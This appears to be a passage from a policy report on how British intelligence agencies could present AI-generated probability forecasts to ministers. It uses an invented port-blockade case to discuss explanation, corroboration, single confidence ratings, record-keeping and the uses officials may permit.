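*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021) treats explanation as a process in which the person explaining and the person listening have to reach agreement on which features of a situation matter and why. It distinguishes a group of features that occur together, a belief about why they do, and a policy that justifies the belief and relates it to action. Britain's security and intelligence agencies partly fund the research centre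 that funded the work.

In the port case, the features might be the recall of reservists, rising insurance rates and warships leaving harbour. The belief is that A is preparing to stop shipping, and the policy is that this justifies watching the harbour more closely. A naval specialist and an economist could accept the same 27% but disagree about the insurance rates. The specialist might consider them irrelevant, while the economist knows that insurers raised rates across the region after a storm. They might resolve this disagreement by talking it through, which a list of each feature's contribution would not let them do.

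The explanation also depends on what the listener wants to do. Baber et al. contrast a trainee, who wants to learn the criteria for a decision, with an analyst, who wants to apply the system's recommendation. They describe explanation as a negotiation in which both sides may need several attempts. This is a reason to give the minister's office the name of someone who can answer questions, as well as a document. CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves*, an article about Baber's work from the same research centre, adds that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision as well as the algorithm.

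People who work with AI in British defence also ask the more basic questions of whether they need AI at all and how to tell whether it is any good, according to *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. Some analysts compared working with AI to babysitting "a narrow-minded genius". Dstl had tried to measure AI's effect on analysis through experiments, but found them less helpful than it had hoped because there were often too few participants for reliable statistics and nobody could know what would have happened if officials had acted differently.

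### How senior British officials reacted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about decision-makers. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews or focus groups. The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election threat using made-up output from a plausible AI classifier.

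The officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to identify a cause. They would investigate because of its output, but would not take high-stakes action on that output alone.

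The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and how it had performed in the past. These participants led the discussion, and others could not follow parts of it. One participant said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. More technical detail could therefore help some officials but exclude others from a decision they share responsibility for.

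These findings come from a single exercise, and the researchers warn that people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. A classifier also identifies something that may already exist, such as a fake video, whereas the port system predicts something that has not happened, so officials might be even more cautious about the 27%. However, some interviewees said that decision-makers want more predictive models, particularly as private companies get better at building them.

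It is sensible to ask for corroboration, but the evidence offered may already be among the model's inputs. If the minister asks for other evidence of a blockade and an analyst produces the intelligence report on the reservists, that report adds no support to the 27%, because the model has already used it. The operator has to check each supporting document against the list of inputs. A new satellite image of ships loading supplies would be better corroboration, since the model has not used it.

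Hughes and colleagues recommended presenting the technical information in layers. The main assessment should be clear to someone with no technical knowledge, and an annex should give more detail to those who want it. Officials could also have a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes meeting. The researchers also proposed a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, with minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known biases. Each agency would then check whether an accredited system suited a particular problem.

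Accreditation shows that a system can produce sound forecasts, but it does not guarantee that a particular forecast is sound. An accredited port system could still use a planted report. The second check matters more for a single forecast, and the operator would have to repeat parts of it whenever the question or data changed.

The study also suggests that officials may want less assurance as they get used to AI, and that briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Familiarity alone would be a poor reason to stop the briefings. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with moderate familiarity were more likely to change their answers in response to AI advice than those with the least. An agency should reduce the briefings only when tests show that officials can distinguish sound forecasts from faulty ones.

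The recommendations date from April 2024, and the study can't show which of them Britain has since adopted. The defence laboratory's guide came out nine months earlier, so it isn't a response to them.

### Reducing uncertainty to one rating

Hughes and colleagues also proposed simplifying the information about a model as that information moves towards the minister. Analysts would first reduce several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to the model's accuracy and past consistency. They would then combine those two into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose an official probability term and describe their confidence in the judgment.

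A single rating is quick to read, and an official with ten minutes for a paper may not look at anything else. But two systems can get the same rating for different reasons. For example, if an agency rates each system by averaging two scores out of 100, systems with different scores can end up with the same average.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency | Combined rating | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
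| P | 90 | 60 | 75 | Run the system several more times and average the results |
| Q | 60 | 90 | 75 | Look for other evidence, because more runs will repeat the same errors |

The rating can also hide the direction of an error. Suppose two systems are each wrong by 10 percentage points on average. The first usually overestimates probabilities, so its 27% means about 17%, while the second usually underestimates them, so its 27% means about 37%. In the earlier example, a $25 million shipment of fuel was worth sending only if the chance of a blockade was above 25%, so it would be worth sending in the second case but not the first. An operator who knows the direction of the error can correct the number, but someone who receives only "27%, medium confidence" can't.

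The layered approach keeps the omitted details available, but officials have to ask for them, and those who know least about AI may not know what to ask. An agency can reduce this problem by always giving the main reason for a rating. "Low confidence, because one informant may be behind both reports of the recall" is almost as quick to read as "low confidence", and it lets the minister ask whether anyone has found a second informant.

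### A statement for the minister

The model statement below, the record behind it and the three permitted uses are this report's proposal, not an official scheme. All the details of the port case are invented. Here, a language model produced the 27%.

> State A is unlikely to blockade B's main port in the next 90 days. A blockade here means armed ships turning merchant vessels back for at least 48 hours. An AI system puts the chance at 27%, up from 12% last month. Analysts who had not seen that figure put it at about 20%. The system's estimate rose mainly because of two reports that A has recalled naval reservists. Both may come from the same informant, and without them the system's estimate is 14%. A's navy is also reportedly short of fuel, which makes a blockade less likely. We have low confidence in our judgment that a blockade is unlikely, because the evidence for the recall is weak and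 there have been too few blockades to test how well the system predicts them. We have asked for more satellite images of A's harbour and will update this assessment within a week. We advise against using the system's figure as the main reason for action.

The statement gives the system's estimate and the analysts' separately because the difference could affect a decision. A $10 million shipment that would prevent $100 million of losses is worth sending whether the probability is 27%, 20% or 14%, so the minister can approve it without deciding whether to believe the system or the informant. If the shipment costs $25 million, only the system's estimate of 27% is high enough to justify sending it.

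Analysts should write down their estimate before they see the system's. Otherwise, they may start from the system's 27% and adjust it slightly, and the minister would mistake the result for an independent estimate.

The statement uses the result of the document test instead of the model's written reasons, because the operator has not shown that those reasons are faithful. The 14% is also easier for the minister to use than a claim that the recall "contributed 13 points", because it is the estimate the system would give if analysts withdrew both reports.

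The statement need not mention every use of AI. Interviewees in the Turing Institute study thought that most assessments would need to state only that AI had played a part, and that listing every minor use could overload readers. A practical rule is to describe the system's role if the probability, the confidence or the decision would be different without its output. Software that translated one of the reports would not normally meet that test, unless the judgment depended on a disputed translation.

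### The record behind the statement

A minister may need only a page, but a reviewer has to be able to reconstruct how the agency reached it. The operator should keep:

- the exact question, the definition of a blockade and the date of the latest data
- the model's name and version, the prompt, the settings and the result of every run
- every document the model received, with a note of which ones may share a source
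- the results of all the tests, including those the system failed
- the analysts' own estimates, with the times at which they made them
- the system's scores on similar events, and how many events there were
- the name of the person who approved the forecast, the use they approved and the date on which approval ends
- the minister's decision and what happened afterwards

Saving every run prevents an operator from repeating the question until the model gives a convenient number. If the supplier withdraws the model, a reviewer may be unable to run it again and will need the saved outputs. The date of the latest data matters because, as CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) warns, a model built on data from one period may not stay relevant.

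Rajhans also recommends logging which explanations an analyst opened before acting. Such a log could show whether anyone opened the list of documents, but not whether they understood it, so a reviewer should still ask the analyst to explain the forecast without looking at the screen.

The technical annex can come from the record. An official who wants more than the statement could first see the results of the document test and the range of answers across runs. If they have clearance, they could then see the full list of sources. The operator should answer any further questions in person and add the answers to the record, so that the next official who asks gets the same explanation.

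### Three permitted uses

The person who approves the forecast should also decide how much weight officials may give it. One can distinguish the two more demanding uses in this table by asking whether officials would make the same decision without the system's number.

| Permitted use | Port example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for collection | Take extra satellite images of A's harbour | A record of the question and inputs, and similar results from repeated runs |
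| One input among several | Send the $10 million shipment, which the analysts' 20% also supports | The main sources behind the number, an estimate that analysts made first, other evidence that the system did not use, and a scored record on related events |
| Main basis for action | Send the $25 million shipment, although the analysts' 20% counts against it | All of the above, enough scored forecasts of the same kind of event, and an explanation that an independent reviewer has tested for faithfulness |

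Using the forecast to prompt collection needs the least evidence, because the new images will help to show whether the suspicion was right. But Hughes and colleagues warn that AI can lead analysts to search the same haystack repeatedly. If the agency points its satellites at the naval harbour after every alert, it could miss preparations at the coastguard's base. It should therefore reserve some collection for places the system has not flagged.

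When decision-makers combine the forecast with other estimates, the greatest danger is counting the same evidence twice. The analysts' 20% is not fully independent of the system's 14% if they read the same two reports on the reservists. The operator could ask the analysts for a second estimate that leaves those reports out. If it falls to 8%, it is below the 10% at which the $10 million shipment is worth sending, so the case for the shipment depends more on the reservists' recall than the system's 14% suggested.

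The 27% does not qualify as the main basis for action. As calculated earlier, the agency would need about 74 independent forecasts to show that a claimed 27% was really 15%, and blockades are too rare to provide that many. A system that predicts more frequent events, such as a ship leaving harbour the next day, could qualify within months.

A minister may still decide to send the $25 million shipment for other reasons, for example because B is an ally and people would die in a shortage. The minister can defend the choice on those grounds, but the record should state them so that nobody later cites the decision as proof that the system was ready for such use.

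Approval should cover only the decision named in the record. If a defence official wants to use the 27% from the fuel paper to justify a naval escort, the operator has to review the figure again. Approval should also end after the 90 days, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or analysts withdraw an important report.
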